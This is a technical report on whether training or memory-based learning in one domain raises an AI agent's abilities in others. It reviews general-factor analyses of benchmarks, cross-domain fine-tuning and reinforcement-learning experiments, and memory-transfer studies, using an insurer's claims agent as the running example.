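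The guarantee needs both d and λ to be small. Files from two companies can look alike but call for opposite answers if one company's policies cover hail damage and the other's exclude it. No fixed rule about hail then works for both companies, so λ is large. A general model that reads the policy before deciding can work for both, which lowers λ.

The distance is a bigger difficulty. A language model can detect whether a file concerns a car and behave differently if it does. The rules it could learn may include two that agree on every motor claim and disagree on every household claim. The distance is then 2, and the bound allows any household error up to 100%. Confinement therefore remains possible in principle for the insurer's real agent, but the theorem does not show that ordinary training would produce it.

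The bound also cannot show that gains will stay inside a domain. When d is large, ability outside the domain may rise a lot or not at all. Swapping the two domains gives a minimum for the household error, εₛ(h) − ½ d − λ, but this falls below zero, and so rules nothing out, once the agent is good at motor claims.

An auditor could still borrow a method from the theory. Ben-David and colleagues estimate how far apart two domains are by training a program to tell their cases apart. The more mistakes it makes, the closer the domains. If a simple program cannot separate motor letters from household letters with the registration numbers blacked out, the label reflects how the company is organized more than any difference in the work.

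### One ability behind many scores

The theorem takes domains two at a time. For a whole panel of tests there is an older and simpler model from psychology. In 1904 Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and proposed that a single general ability lay behind all of them. In a version that suits the insurer's panel, the score in domain j is

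xⱼ = aⱼ g + sⱼ

where g is general ability and sⱼ is a specific part that counts only in domain j. The loading aⱼ measures how strongly the test depends on general ability. Scores are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely they spread from one model to the next. An adaptation may change g, the specific parts, or both:

Δⱼ = aⱼ Δg + Δsⱼ

Let the loadings be 0.6 for motor claims, 0.5 for tax returns and 0.7 for contract disputes. A round of training teaches the agent to read more carefully, which raises g by 0.2, and also teaches it the price of bumpers and much else about cars, which raises the specific part for motor claims by 0.5. The changes are then:

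- Motor claims: 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.62
- Tax returns: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10
- Contract disputes: 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14

The spillover ratios are 0.16 for tax returns and 0.23 for contract disputes. Training covered neither subject, and the contract score rose more only because that test depends more on general ability.

### Scores of released models

Researchers can estimate the loadings from the scores of many models on the same tests. If general ability matters, models that do well on one test will do well on the rest, and one weighted sum of the scores will capture most of the differences between models. The sum that captures the most is the first principal component. Factor analysis is similar but considers only the variation that the tests share.

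In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), Ilić and Gignac measured how test scores correlate across models on a public leaderboard. They first discarded 85% of the entries, mostly because they were near-copies of one another. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, whereas human test scores typically correlate at 0.45 to 0.50. The average loading on the general factor was 0.81. The tests were all verbal or mathematical, which they concede may have inflated the factor. They also left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, the mastery of material met in training.

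Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, examined models before any post-training. Three components captured about 97% of the variation in test scores. The first was a weighted average of every test, the second emphasised mathematics and code, and the third mainly reflected programming. Within each family of models, the first component rose steadily with the logarithm of the computation used in training. Ruan and colleagues could use such components to predict how well GPT-4 would work as an agent from the results of weaker models alone.

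Subject boundaries make little difference to how closely test results correlate. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sorted tests into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation was 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different ones. Epoch AI also publishes an index, built from 41 tests, that it treats as a single scale of capability.

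However, much of the agreement between tests arises because models have improved over time. A model from 2025 does far better than one from 2019 at almost everything, so it will score higher on almost any two tests. When Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, removed the steady rise over time from each test's scores, the general factor shrank but did not disappear, and all ten correlations stayed positive.

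Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied a similar correction to a July 2026 leaderboard that includes four tests of paid professional or agentic work. Release date alone accounted for about half of the variation in the leading factor. Correcting for date lowered that factor's share of the common variation by about 15 percentage points, but the uncertainty range included no drop at all. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which did not correct for release date, also found a single factor.

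| Source | Models | Tests | Share of variation on the first dimension | Share after removing release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | Not estimated |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% | Not estimated |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | Not estimated |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 77% |
| Zhu | 96 configurations | 12 | 79% of all variation; 74.5% of common variation | 59.6% of common variation |

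Researchers agree less about how many distinct abilities models have. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors and concluded that capabilities are not monolithic. The largest factor, comprehension, accounted for only 33% of the common variation, according to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026). *From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon and colleagues, 2025) found eight skills, and on some of them, models that did well at one group of tasks did worse at another. The count depends partly on the statistical rule for when to stop adding factors and, as the *ADELE technical blog* points out, on which abilities the tests cover.

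Prediction avoids the problem of counting dimensions. Zhu hid one professional test at a time and predicted its scores from the other tests. The plain average of the other tests accounted for 77% of the differences between models, and using three factors raised this to 81%. The three factors had no advantage under a different family of prediction methods, which fitted these tests less well. So the extra dimensions probably exist, but they add little to what can be learned about a released model from a general score.

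Seven of the ten correlations between tests became negative once the first component was subtracted, which Krakauer interprets as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. Much of this pattern results from the subtraction itself. The five tests have almost equal weights in the component, so each model's five remainders must add up to roughly zero. Five equally variable quantities that always sum to zero have an average correlation of −0.25, and the reported average is −0.24. The differences between pairs may be more informative. Competition mathematics and doctoral-level science were still positively correlated (0.59), while school arithmetic and doctoral-level science were negatively correlated (−0.80). Both figures are uncertain because they come from only 19 models.

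Abilities can also rise together from very different levels. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons on nine benchmarks. In early 2025 the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes in software, mathematics and science questions. Their horizons for operating a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing about as fast. The horizon of Tesla's driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

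Models have since gone far beyond those levels, but in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR still expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. One general ability could produce this pattern if some tasks are harder for models than others, and so could developers working on every field at once.

### From many models to one agent

Studies of released models compare different models with one another, but the insurer needs to know how further training in one domain changes a model's abilities in others. Large garages tend to do better paintwork and engine repairs than small ones because they can afford good equipment for both, but that doesn't mean sending the painter on a course will improve the engine repairs.

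In the general-factor model, the correlation between two tests depends on their loadings and on how much g varies across released models. g varies a great deal because developers have changed model size, data and training methods, and have trained their models on nearly every subject. None of this determines Δg, the change in g from a single adaptation.

Suppose the three loadings are the same and the score on motor claims again rises by 0.62. If the gain is entirely specific to motor claims, the scores on tax returns and contracts do not change. If it is entirely general, g has risen by 0.62 / 0.6 = 1.03, and the scores rise by 0.52 on tax returns and 0.72 on contracts. The spillover ratio for contracts could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 1.17, or outside that range if some abilities fell, even with the same correlations across models.

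Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* names the two extremes. In a "deep" world, one ability governs success at superficially unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers spend money on each because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Keeping a system's learning within a declared domain would be hopeless in the deep world and fairly easy in the contingent one.

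Epoch AI found a hint of the contingent world in its own data. The first component accounted for about half of the variation. The second, barely distinguishable from noise, was higher for models that were good at working as agents and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude from 2024 and 2025. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this had not made Claude exceptional at mathematics. Epoch AI does not treat this as strong evidence, which seems reasonable, since it concerns the choices of one company.

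Abilities can also change unevenly during post-training. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues separated a general ability from six test-specific parts in *AI Cartography* (2026), using data on more than 4,000 open models. Larger models had more general ability. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to do what users ask, was associated with a much higher specific score for following instructions (+1.82) and a lower one for a test of "soft reasoning" (−1.03). Gains of this kind would leave most scores on a panel of tests unchanged and lower some.

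The same data allow a rough comparison for narrow training. Models tuned for one domain had a coefficient of −1.16 on general ability, after adjusting for size, and models with no post-training had −1.19. If narrow tuning raised all abilities, the tuned models' coefficient should have been clearly higher. But the comparison is between different models from different makers, and people who tune a model for medicine may have started from a weaker one.

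Hardy and colleagues also found that, after accounting for general ability, the test a question comes from only partly explains which other questions it is related to. Some of their statistical models fitted well even after the researchers had shuffled questions between tests. A panel with one test per domain may therefore have closely related questions on both sides of the boundary.

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson argued that a general factor, g, can appear without any general ability causing it, if each test draws on many small skills and different tests draw on some of the same ones. Krakauer lists this among the alternatives to treating g as a cause, along with mutualism, in which separate abilities help one another grow.

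If Thomson's account fits language models, practice on motor claims improves the particular skills used in that work, and scores on other tasks rise according to how many of those skills the tasks use. Scores on contract disputes might rise a lot and scores on tax returns not at all, whatever the tasks' loadings on the general factor. A regulator would then need a test for each neighbouring domain, because a single test of general ability could miss a large gain in one of them.

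Comparisons across models are the right evidence when a supplier replaces the model underneath the insurer's agent, because the insurer then moves from one released model to another, which is the change these studies measure. In Krakauer's data, average scores rose by 9 points a year on a broad test of knowledge and by 34 points a year on competition mathematics. An insurer that accepts a model one year newer should expect gains on most of its panel, and those gains would probably exceed a two-point ceiling on the first day.

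## Experiments that train in one domain and test in others

The most direct way to learn what an adaptation does is to test a model on many kinds of task, train it on one kind, and test it again. Researchers have run many such experiments since 2025, nearly all on open models that are much weaker than the leading commercial ones. These experiments also change the model's weights, so they are a poor guide to agents that learn by keeping notes. Performance outside the training domain rose sharply in some experiments and fell sharply in others.

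The researchers train their models in two ways. In imitation, usually called supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce worked solutions, often ones that a stronger model wrote. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. The insurer could train its agent to imitate the files of its best claims handlers, or let it propose settlements and reward the ones that held up. Most of the scores below are pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves on a single attempt.

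### Office training and software repairs

Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to the insurer's case, reported in *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering*. Post-training is any training that follows a model's initial training on large amounts of text. The researchers post-trained Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open model with 122 billion weights, of which about 10 billion are active at a time.

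The 363 training tasks came from office work, such as reconciling spreadsheets, researching on the web, managing files and scheduling. None involved software engineering. A successful attempt typically took 30 to 40 rounds of tool use. A program checked the final state of the files and services against several criteria, and the model had to meet all of them to solve the task.

The model rarely got far enough on its own to earn a reward, so it first trained by imitating 3,000 good attempts by another model, Kimi K2.6. It then trained with reinforcement learning, making eight attempts at each task. The reward for each attempt was the share of criteria it satisfied.

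| Test | Before | After | Change in points | Spillover ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out office tasks | 10.0% | 27.5% | +17.5 | |
| Toolathlon: long tasks that combine many tools | 22.2% | 31.8% | +9.6 | 0.55 |
| SWE-Bench Pro: fixing issues in real software projects | 20.5% | 26.3% | +5.8 | 0.33 |
| BFCL-V4: calling software functions correctly | 55.7% | 59.2% | +3.5 | 0.20 |

The model gained about one point on software for every three it gained on office work. If the insurer's agent behaved the same way, a two-point limit on software gains would let it improve by about six points on its own tasks.

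These ratios are rough because there were only 40 held-out office tasks, of which the model solved 4 before training and 11 after. Two fewer office successes after training would have raised the ratio for software to 0.46. The software score is more reliable because it is based on 731 tasks. The model solved about 42 more of these after training than before. It newly solved 77, so it must also have failed about 35 that it used to solve. The counts are not fully consistent, since the researchers list 12 newly solved office tasks, while the trained model's score implies that it solved only 11 in total.

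Ritchie and colleagues also looked at how the model went about its tasks. On the software tasks, it ran formal tests in 73.3% of its attempts, up from 37.5%. It added an average of 112 lines of code, down from 416, and changed more of the files that the reference solution changes. It looked things up about as often as before, but the share of what it read that it had already seen in that attempt fell from 22.5% to 14.3%.

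Pairs of attempts at the same task show similar changes in office and software work. One office task was to reconcile a library's history books with records in several files. The original model read part of a spreadsheet, extracted 44 books and checked that its list was in order, but never checked whether it had read the whole catalogue. The trained model compared two views of the workbook and confirmed that both contained the same 347 history authors. In a software task, the original model rewrote a component of a chat program and confirmed that the new functions existed, but other parts of the program still called the old ones. The trained model searched for those calls and updated them. In both tasks the trained model checked for omissions, which is much the same habit an agent would learn from checking whether a garage's estimate covers all the damage.

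The researchers chose these pairs from tasks that only the trained model solved, and used an AI model to find where the failed attempts went wrong. The pairs therefore illustrate the change but don't show how common it was. The rise in testing is better evidence, because a program counted the tests across all 731 tasks.

The experiment has larger weaknesses. It covers one model and one training run. The researchers did not train the same model on a similar amount of software work, so it is unclear how the 5.8-point gain compares with the gain from direct training. They report no scores from between the two stages, and some of the gain may come from copying Kimi K2.6's habits. The researchers work for Surge AI, which sells training data and benefits if such data proves widely useful.

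Most of these doubts concern why the software score rose, so they would not help an insurer that had promised no gain in software. An inspector who read all 363 tasks would have found only office work. The training would therefore have complied with a limit on which tasks the system trains on, but violated a limit on which skills improve.

### Common skills rise more easily than rare ones

Models improve in some domains after almost any training. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a collection of problems called Guru that covers maths, code, science, logic, tables and simulation (working out what a program will do without running it). They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights on one domain at a time, with 3,000 examples per domain.

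Models improved substantially at maths, code and science after training in other domains. On logic, simulation and table questions, they mostly improved only after training on data from the same domain. Even within maths and code, training elsewhere helped more on easy tests than on hard ones. The researchers think this pattern arises because the models' initial training already included a great deal of maths, code and science, so practice on other subjects can bring that knowledge out. Their method may overstate spillover somewhat, because they kept the version of each model with the best average across all the tests, whereas an insurer would keep the version that was best at motor claims.

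*When Domains Interact* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, with 5,000 examples per domain. The table gives the gains in points.

| Trained on | Maths test | Science test | Logic test | Puzzle test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

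Training on logic improved maths almost as much as training on maths did, but training on maths improved logic far less than training on logic did. Spillover therefore depends on direction, so finding that training on contracts has little effect on motor claims would not show that training on motor claims has little effect on contracts. This works against the insurer, because its declared domain is unusual, while models have practised many of the abilities outside it, such as arithmetic and programming, heavily in initial training.

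Some of the gains probably came from the model learning how to answer a question. The science test is multiple choice with four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The model started at 8% to 11%, which suggests that it often failed to give a usable answer. After training on maths or logic it scored about 20%, which is still worse than guessing and gives no sign that it had learned any science. Part of the gain in maths may have the same cause. The experiment used a model that had received no post-training. A commercial product can already present an answer properly, so it would have less to gain in this way.

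Training can also have little effect in its own domain and a large one elsewhere. For *Reasoning Gym* (2025), Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues built more than 100 programs that generate problems, and used them to train a small model that had already learned to follow instructions. After the model practised on some games, its score on a game it had not practised rose from 0% to only 3.3%. In a separate trial, training on games raised its algebra score from 23.8% to 45.6% and lowered its score on abstract pattern puzzles by 2.2 points. An auditor who saw only the games score might conclude that the training had failed, and would miss that the algebra score had nearly doubled.

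Skill in using tools also carries over between subjects. In *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write and run short programs while solving maths problems, then tested it on science and general questions. A model without this training averaged 44.7% on these questions without the tool and 38.7% with it, because it used the tool badly. The model trained on maths averaged 53.2% with the tool. The comparison is imperfect because the first model had received instruction tuning and the maths-trained model had not. Still, knowing when to run a calculation instead of guessing is useful in any subject that involves numbers, such as tax.

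### Training that lowers other scores

In other experiments, the same kind of training made models worse at some tasks outside the domain. Li, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Can One Domain Help Others?*, trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on 10,000 maths problems. Its average score rose from 9.1% to 24.1% on logic puzzles but fell from 67.5% to 60.6% on coding. When they trained it on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, its coding average fell to 29.6%.

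Li and colleagues conclude that maths training helps with puzzles and hurts coding. The evidence that it hurts coding is weaker than it looks. After training on the maths problems, the model's score on one coding test rose from 70.1% to 82.0%, while its score on another fell from 64.8% to 39.2%. Both tests ask for short Python programs, and the model is unlikely to have become both much better and much worse at writing them. A change in how it presented its answers is a more plausible explanation. When Li and colleagues trained the model on code instead, they found that rigid formatting made its answers to other questions hard to extract. Countdown training also lowered the coding score of an instruction-tuned version of the model by only 2.3 points.

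The losses in agents are harder to dismiss. *Function-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle as Mid-Training for Coding Agent Foundation Models* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports training a coding model with 14 billion weights on recorded attempts to repair software. The model's score on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of such repairs, rose from 4.0% to 26.2%. Its score fell from 37.2% to 24.1% on LiveCodeBench, which tests competition-style programming, and from 23.2% to 15.8% on a test of calling functions. The spillover ratios are −0.59 and −0.33, respectively. The score on a version of the same function-calling test rose in the experiment by Ritchie and colleagues, whose training used a wider mix of tools and ended with reinforcement learning.

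Reinforcement learning can cause such losses too. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in one simulated environment at a time: an online shop, a box-pushing puzzle, a household or a science laboratory. They report 18 scores for environments outside the training, and 16 of them fell. Household training, for instance, raised success on household tasks by 47.2 points but cut success in the shop from 34.4% to 15.2%.

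Losses like these would not break the insurer's rule, but they can depend on small choices in the training. When Wang and colleagues added a stage of training on ordinary Python functions before the same agent training, the LiveCodeBench score ended at 35.2%, close to where it had started. The score on a test of customer-service conversations, which had fallen from 5.7% to 3.4% without the added stage, rose to 7.3%. Neither stage contained customer-service conversations. An insurer could therefore turn a loss in one domain into a gain by changing its training, without adding data from that domain.

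The effect of training on other domains also depends on the base model. Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 maths problems with the same reinforcement learning (*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, October 2026). They tested both models on 18 benchmarks, 14 of them outside maths. On 8 of those 14, one model improved and the other got worse. On a planning test, Qwen gained 11.8 points and Gemma lost 4.3, while on tool use Qwen lost 8.2 and Gemma gained 9.3. Gemma had already been instruction-tuned before the experiment, and Qwen had not. An insurer that had measured its agent's spillover into other domains would have to measure it again whenever the supplier replaced the model.

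The order of updates also matters. Yang and colleagues found that training on maths after science lowered the science score by 12.9 points, while training on maths first left it 2.5 points higher than training on science alone. An auditor therefore cannot measure each update's effect separately and add up the results.

### The transferability index

With results this mixed, it is tempting to reduce each experiment to one number. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, proposed a transferability index for models trained on maths. For each group of tests, they first calculate the average relative gain:

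ΔR = average of (new score − old score) / old score

They then divide the gain on another group of tests by the gain on maths:

Transferability index = 100 × ΔR(other tests) / ΔR(maths tests)

An index of 50 means scores outside maths rose half as much as maths scores, relative to their starting levels. A negative index means scores outside maths fell while maths scores rose. The index resembles the spillover ratio but uses relative gains instead of point gains. A rise from 10% to 20% counts as a gain of 100%, while a rise from 50% to 60% counts as 20%. A test with a very low starting score can therefore dominate the result.

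Huan and colleagues calculated the index for more than 20 open models that other developers had trained to reason. Models trained by reinforcement learning consistently scored higher than those trained by imitation. Many of the imitation-trained models had become worse at tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Because the models differed in many other ways, the researchers ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen3-14B on the same maths problems by reinforcement learning and by imitating a larger model's solutions, which included long reasoning for one imitation version and left it out for another.

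| Measure | Before training | Reinforcement learning | Imitation, long reasoning | Imitation, no long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, average of four tests | 27.7% | 53.8% | 49.8% | 32.3% |
| Competition programming | 29.7% | 40.6% | 21.9% | 23.5% |
| Following instructions | 69.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% | 41.4% |
| Index for other reasoning tests | | 79.6 | 68.6 | 741.5 |
| Index for tests that need little reasoning | | 29.3 | −41.2 | −250.2 |

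The index of 741.5 is large because this version barely improved at maths, which made the divisor tiny. It does not mean that this version transferred its skills better than the others.

The index of 79.6 depends largely on one of the four tests in the "other reasoning" group. On that test, which measures planning, the model went from 10.7% before training to 65.4% after, a relative gain of more than 500% that outweighs the results of the other three. Cheng, Huang and colleagues later tested the same untrained model on the same planning test and measured 54.3%. With that starting score, the index for reinforcement learning falls to about 14. Without the planning test, scores in the group rose by an average of 9.5 percentage points while maths rose by 26.2, a spillover ratio of 0.36.

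This index would work poorly in a regulation, because a company could lower its index by starting from a well-prompted model, or raise it by starting from a badly prompted one, without changing what the model learned. A table of the individual scores is harder to misread.

The contrast between the two training methods does not depend on the index. The version trained by reinforcement learning gained 10.9 points in competition programming and kept its ability to follow instructions, while both imitation versions got worse at both. Huan and colleagues also compared the probabilities that each model gave to possible next words before and after training, and found that imitation changed them much more. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning works on answers the model already gives, while imitation shifts its writing towards another model's on every subject.

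*How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) broke reasoning into calculating, listing cases, simulating a process, recalling facts and finding errors. Reinforcement learning left a fairly even profile across these skills, while imitation improved one or two and pushed others, such as simulating and listing cases, below their starting level. The October 2026 retest by Cheng, Huang and colleagues supports this contrast but found it less sharp. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside maths after imitation, and on 10 of them after reinforcement learning, though mostly by much less.

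### Elicitation or new skill

Ritchie and colleagues suggest that their office-trained model became better at applying the programming knowledge it already had. It cannot have learned programming from spreadsheets. Bringing out an existing ability, rather than teaching a new one, is called elicitation.

Researchers try to distinguish new abilities from more reliable use of existing ones by allowing a model many attempts at each problem. If the original model solves a problem at least once in 1,024 tries, it could already do it in some sense, and training may only have made the successful answer more frequent. Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B this way on problems from a 2024 maths competition, before and after maths training. Training made the model more reliable, raising its success rate on a single attempt from 15.7% to 33.5%, but it reduced the share of problems the model could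 solve within 1,024 attempts from 90.0% to 83.3%.

On BoxNet, a planning task that was not in the training data, success on a single attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. Cheng, Hao and colleagues reported a similar split a year earlier. On competition maths, their smaller trained model lost its lead over the original at 64 attempts. On a type of logic puzzle that is probably rare in initial training, the trained models solved problems that the originals did not. The researchers take this as a sign of new skill, though they warn that the result also depends on how much randomness they allow in the model's answers.

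Even a wider range of methods does not prove that a model has learned a new one. Cheng, Huang and colleagues compared the methods a model used before and after training in 16 answers to each of 240 questions. The average number of methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method absent from the original model's 16 answers to that question. On one programming problem, all 16 of the original model's answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's answers used a faster search. The original model may well use that search once in a hundred attempts, which a sample of 16 would usually miss.

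Their theory explains how large gains and losses can occur without any new method. In it, a model answers in two steps, by choosing a method and then carrying it out. Reinforcement learning keeps the methods that the training problems favour and drops the rest, without changing the relative frequency of those it keeps. If the model carries out each method as well as before, and a suitable method always succeeds, then its success rate on a new task is:

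P(success) = P₀(methods that survive and suit the task) / P₀(methods that survive)

P₀ is how often the original model chose those methods on the new task. Suppose the claims agent, when given a contract dispute, compares the documents clause by clause 20% of the time, relies on the latest letter 50% of the time and goes by the usual outcome 30% of the time. Only the comparison gives the right answer, so the agent succeeds in 20% of disputes.

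If training on motor claims favours both the comparison and the latest letter, the agent drops the third method and its success rate on contracts becomes 0.2 / 0.7, or 29%. The rate is 100% if training favours only the comparison, and zero if it favours only the latest letter. The agent has learned nothing about contracts in any of these cases. Real models are more complicated than this example, and the theory also assumes that the training problems do not interfere with one another. But the theory fits the finding that the same training can help one model and harm another, because the two start with different tendencies.

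Whether a rule should treat elicited gains differently depends on the rule's purpose. An agent that gets one contract dispute in five right is of little use to a law firm, but it becomes valuable if training raises that to nine in ten. The improvement affects the firm's competitors in the same way whether or not the ability was already there. If the aim is to keep the agent out of other people's work, the rule should count any gain in what the agent reliably does, which pass@1 measures.

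The distinction between elicited gains and new skills is easier to justify in a rule against dangerous abilities. Where a program can check the answers, as it often can in software, a user can run the original model a thousand times and keep an attempt that works. Training the model to succeed more reliably saves money, but it adds less to what the user could already achieve. A regulator could therefore test the model before release with good prompts, suitable tools and many attempts, and set the ceilings from the best results. Elicited gains would then mostly fall within limits the regulator had already accepted, and gains above the ceilings would more often reflect new skills. However, the ceilings would be high, so the agent could become much more useful outside its domain without reaching them.

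### Ways to reduce spillover

Imitation holds down scores outside the training domain the most, but by damaging the model. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B to imitate maths solutions, its score for following instructions fell from 66.2% to 22.0%, and its score for handling harmful requests correctly from 74.0% to 24.5%. The insurer would have an agent that ignored instructions and was easier to misuse.

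Some of the damage may also be superficial. The same model's score on one science test fell from 42.2% to 0.0%, while its score on a test of graduate-level science rose from 42.4% to 56.1%. The model evidently retained its knowledge of science but probably stopped giving some answers in the form the first test required. A different prompt or a little more training might bring those answers back, so an auditor could not take the zero as proof of confinement.

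Harder training problems may limit spillover with fewer drawbacks. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained one copy of a 7-billion-weight model on maths problems of all levels and another mainly on difficult ones. The second copy scored 2.8 to 6.3 points higher in maths and 9.2 points lower on an easy coding test. But the two copies scored about the same on a harder coding test, and on two tests involving tables, the second copy scored 3.0 points lower on one and 3.5 points higher on the other. The insurer could try this by training only on disputed claims, but it could not choose which other abilities the training would hold back.

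Plain training material might also make agents lose more of their other abilities. Liu and colleagues found that agents kept more of these abilities when they trained in environments with detailed descriptions and long sequences of steps. Even adding irrelevant details to the descriptions helped, raising the success rate on household tasks from 10.8% to 17.8% for an agent trained in the online shop. Letting the agent reason step by step during training also helped it keep its other abilities, but didn't always improve its performance in the training environment.

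Someone who wanted less spillover could instead strip the claim files down to bare facts and train the agent to answer without reasoning. But real claims are long and full of irrelevant detail, so an agent trained this way might handle them worse. The evidence is also indirect, because most of the other abilities fell in these experiments and the changes affected how far they fell. Nobody has shown that plain material would reduce a gain like the one from office work to software.

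The insurer could also stop training when any test outside the domain reaches its ceiling. This works with any method and any model, provided that the panel includes the right tests. The spillover ratio determines how much improvement within the domain is lost. If the scores in the experiment by Ritchie and colleagues rose in proportion throughout training, a two-point ceiling on Toolathlon's tasks alone would have stopped training after the model had gained 3.6 of its 17.5 points in office work, or about a fifth of the improvement.

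## Agents that learn through memory, skills and rewritten instructions

An insurer that doesn't want to stop training so early could leave the weights alone and let the agent learn from its notes.

Suppose the agent settles a rear-end collision for €2,400, and the garage then finds another €900 of damage behind the bumper. The insurer's software saves a record of the claim, with every document the agent opened, every step it took and the final bill. A language model then judges whether the settlement proved correct and condenses the record into notes. One note applies only to this garage, whose first estimates leave out parts behind the bumper. Another is a general instruction to list what the photographs cannot show before proposing a sum.

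The software turns each note into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When a new claim arrives, the software computes its embedding, finds the three closest notes and adds them to the agent's instructions. After the agent handles the claim, the software adds the claim's record to the store. *Remember Me, Refine Me* (2025) reports that points distilled from records help agents much more than whole records do, and that agents improve further when the software adds entries selectively and removes outdated ones.

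Agents can learn more through memory than through training. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 109 tasks in four environments: a software project, a suite of apps, a simulated laboratory and a financial database. A model with 9 billion weights worked through related tasks in sequence, and the researchers scored each task before the model could learn from it. The model succeeded on 28.8% of attempts without learning, 37.0% with the best method of updating its weights, 49.4% with the best memory method and 51.6% with both. On the database, which had the most tasks, training did slightly better than memory (33.1% against 32.7%), so memory's advantage may shrink as an agent gains experience. Still, a rule that covered only retraining would have missed most of the overall improvement.

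Much of that improvement seems specific to the environment in which the agents worked. Agents with memory spent fewer steps searching program files and reading documentation, apparently because they already knew that environment, and such knowledge is of little use in another one.

### From one kind of coding to another

*Memory Transfer Learning* (Kim, Kang et al., 2026) tested whether memories from some coding benchmarks help on others. The researchers ran GPT-5-mini on six benchmarks and stored its attempts as memories in four formats. They then tested it on each benchmark using only memories from the other five. Scores are the share of tasks the model solved at least once in three attempts.

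| Memory format | What it contains | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 52.3% |
| Trajectory | Every command and its output | 53.4% |
| Workflow | A goal and the commands that served it | 53.8% |
| Summary | An account of the task and why the attempt worked or failed | 54.6% |
| Insight | General advice without file names or other details | 56.0% |

Judging by the scores, the model solved 18 more of the 491 tasks with insights, but only 5 more with trajectories. Seven of the 18 came from a benchmark on reproducing astrophysics papers. The machine-learning benchmark score rose by 8.3 points, but that benchmark appears to have only 12 tasks, so the rise may reflect a single task. On a single attempt (pass@1), insights raised the average from 43.5% to 45.4%. This 1.9-point gain would fall just under a two-point ceiling, although the score on the astrophysics benchmark doubled from 5.9%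 to 11.9%.

The agent mostly carried over ways of working. When Kim and colleagues had a model classify the reasons for new successes, specific algorithms accounted for only 5.5%. More often, the notes contained advice to inspect files before editing them, make small changes, follow the required output format and write its own tests. In one case, a note from competitive programming included advice to run a quick test after each fix. With that note, the agent repaired a fault in a large web framework that it had failed to repair without it. Ritchie and colleagues saw a similar habit of checking carry over from office work to software when they trained a model's weights.

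Detailed records sometimes lower performance. With trajectories, the score on command-line terminal tasks fell from 31.5% to 27.0%. An agent with a stored workflow copied a way of writing files from an R project into a C++ project and overwrote existing files without checking their structure.

All six benchmarks involve code, and most of their tasks use the same languages and tools. The "domains" are therefore kinds of coding, more like motor and household insurance claims than like motor claims and tax returns in how much they differ.

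### Memory outside programming

The results are less consistent when the domains differ more. In *From Memory to Skills* (2026), agents that started with memory and skills from another domain did better in all six pairings tested, by 2.6 to 5.1 points. But these agents also kept learning in the new domain, so they had more total experience than the agents they were compared with. *Use and Disuse* (2026) reports moving memories from household tasks to science experiments, and from answering questions to checking facts. Only two of the memory methods did better with the moved memories in both cases than when they started empty.

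The effect also depends on the environment in which the agent uses the stored attempts. Mirtaheri and colleagues found that attempts from each of the other three environments raised success on software repairs but lowered it in the suite of apps.

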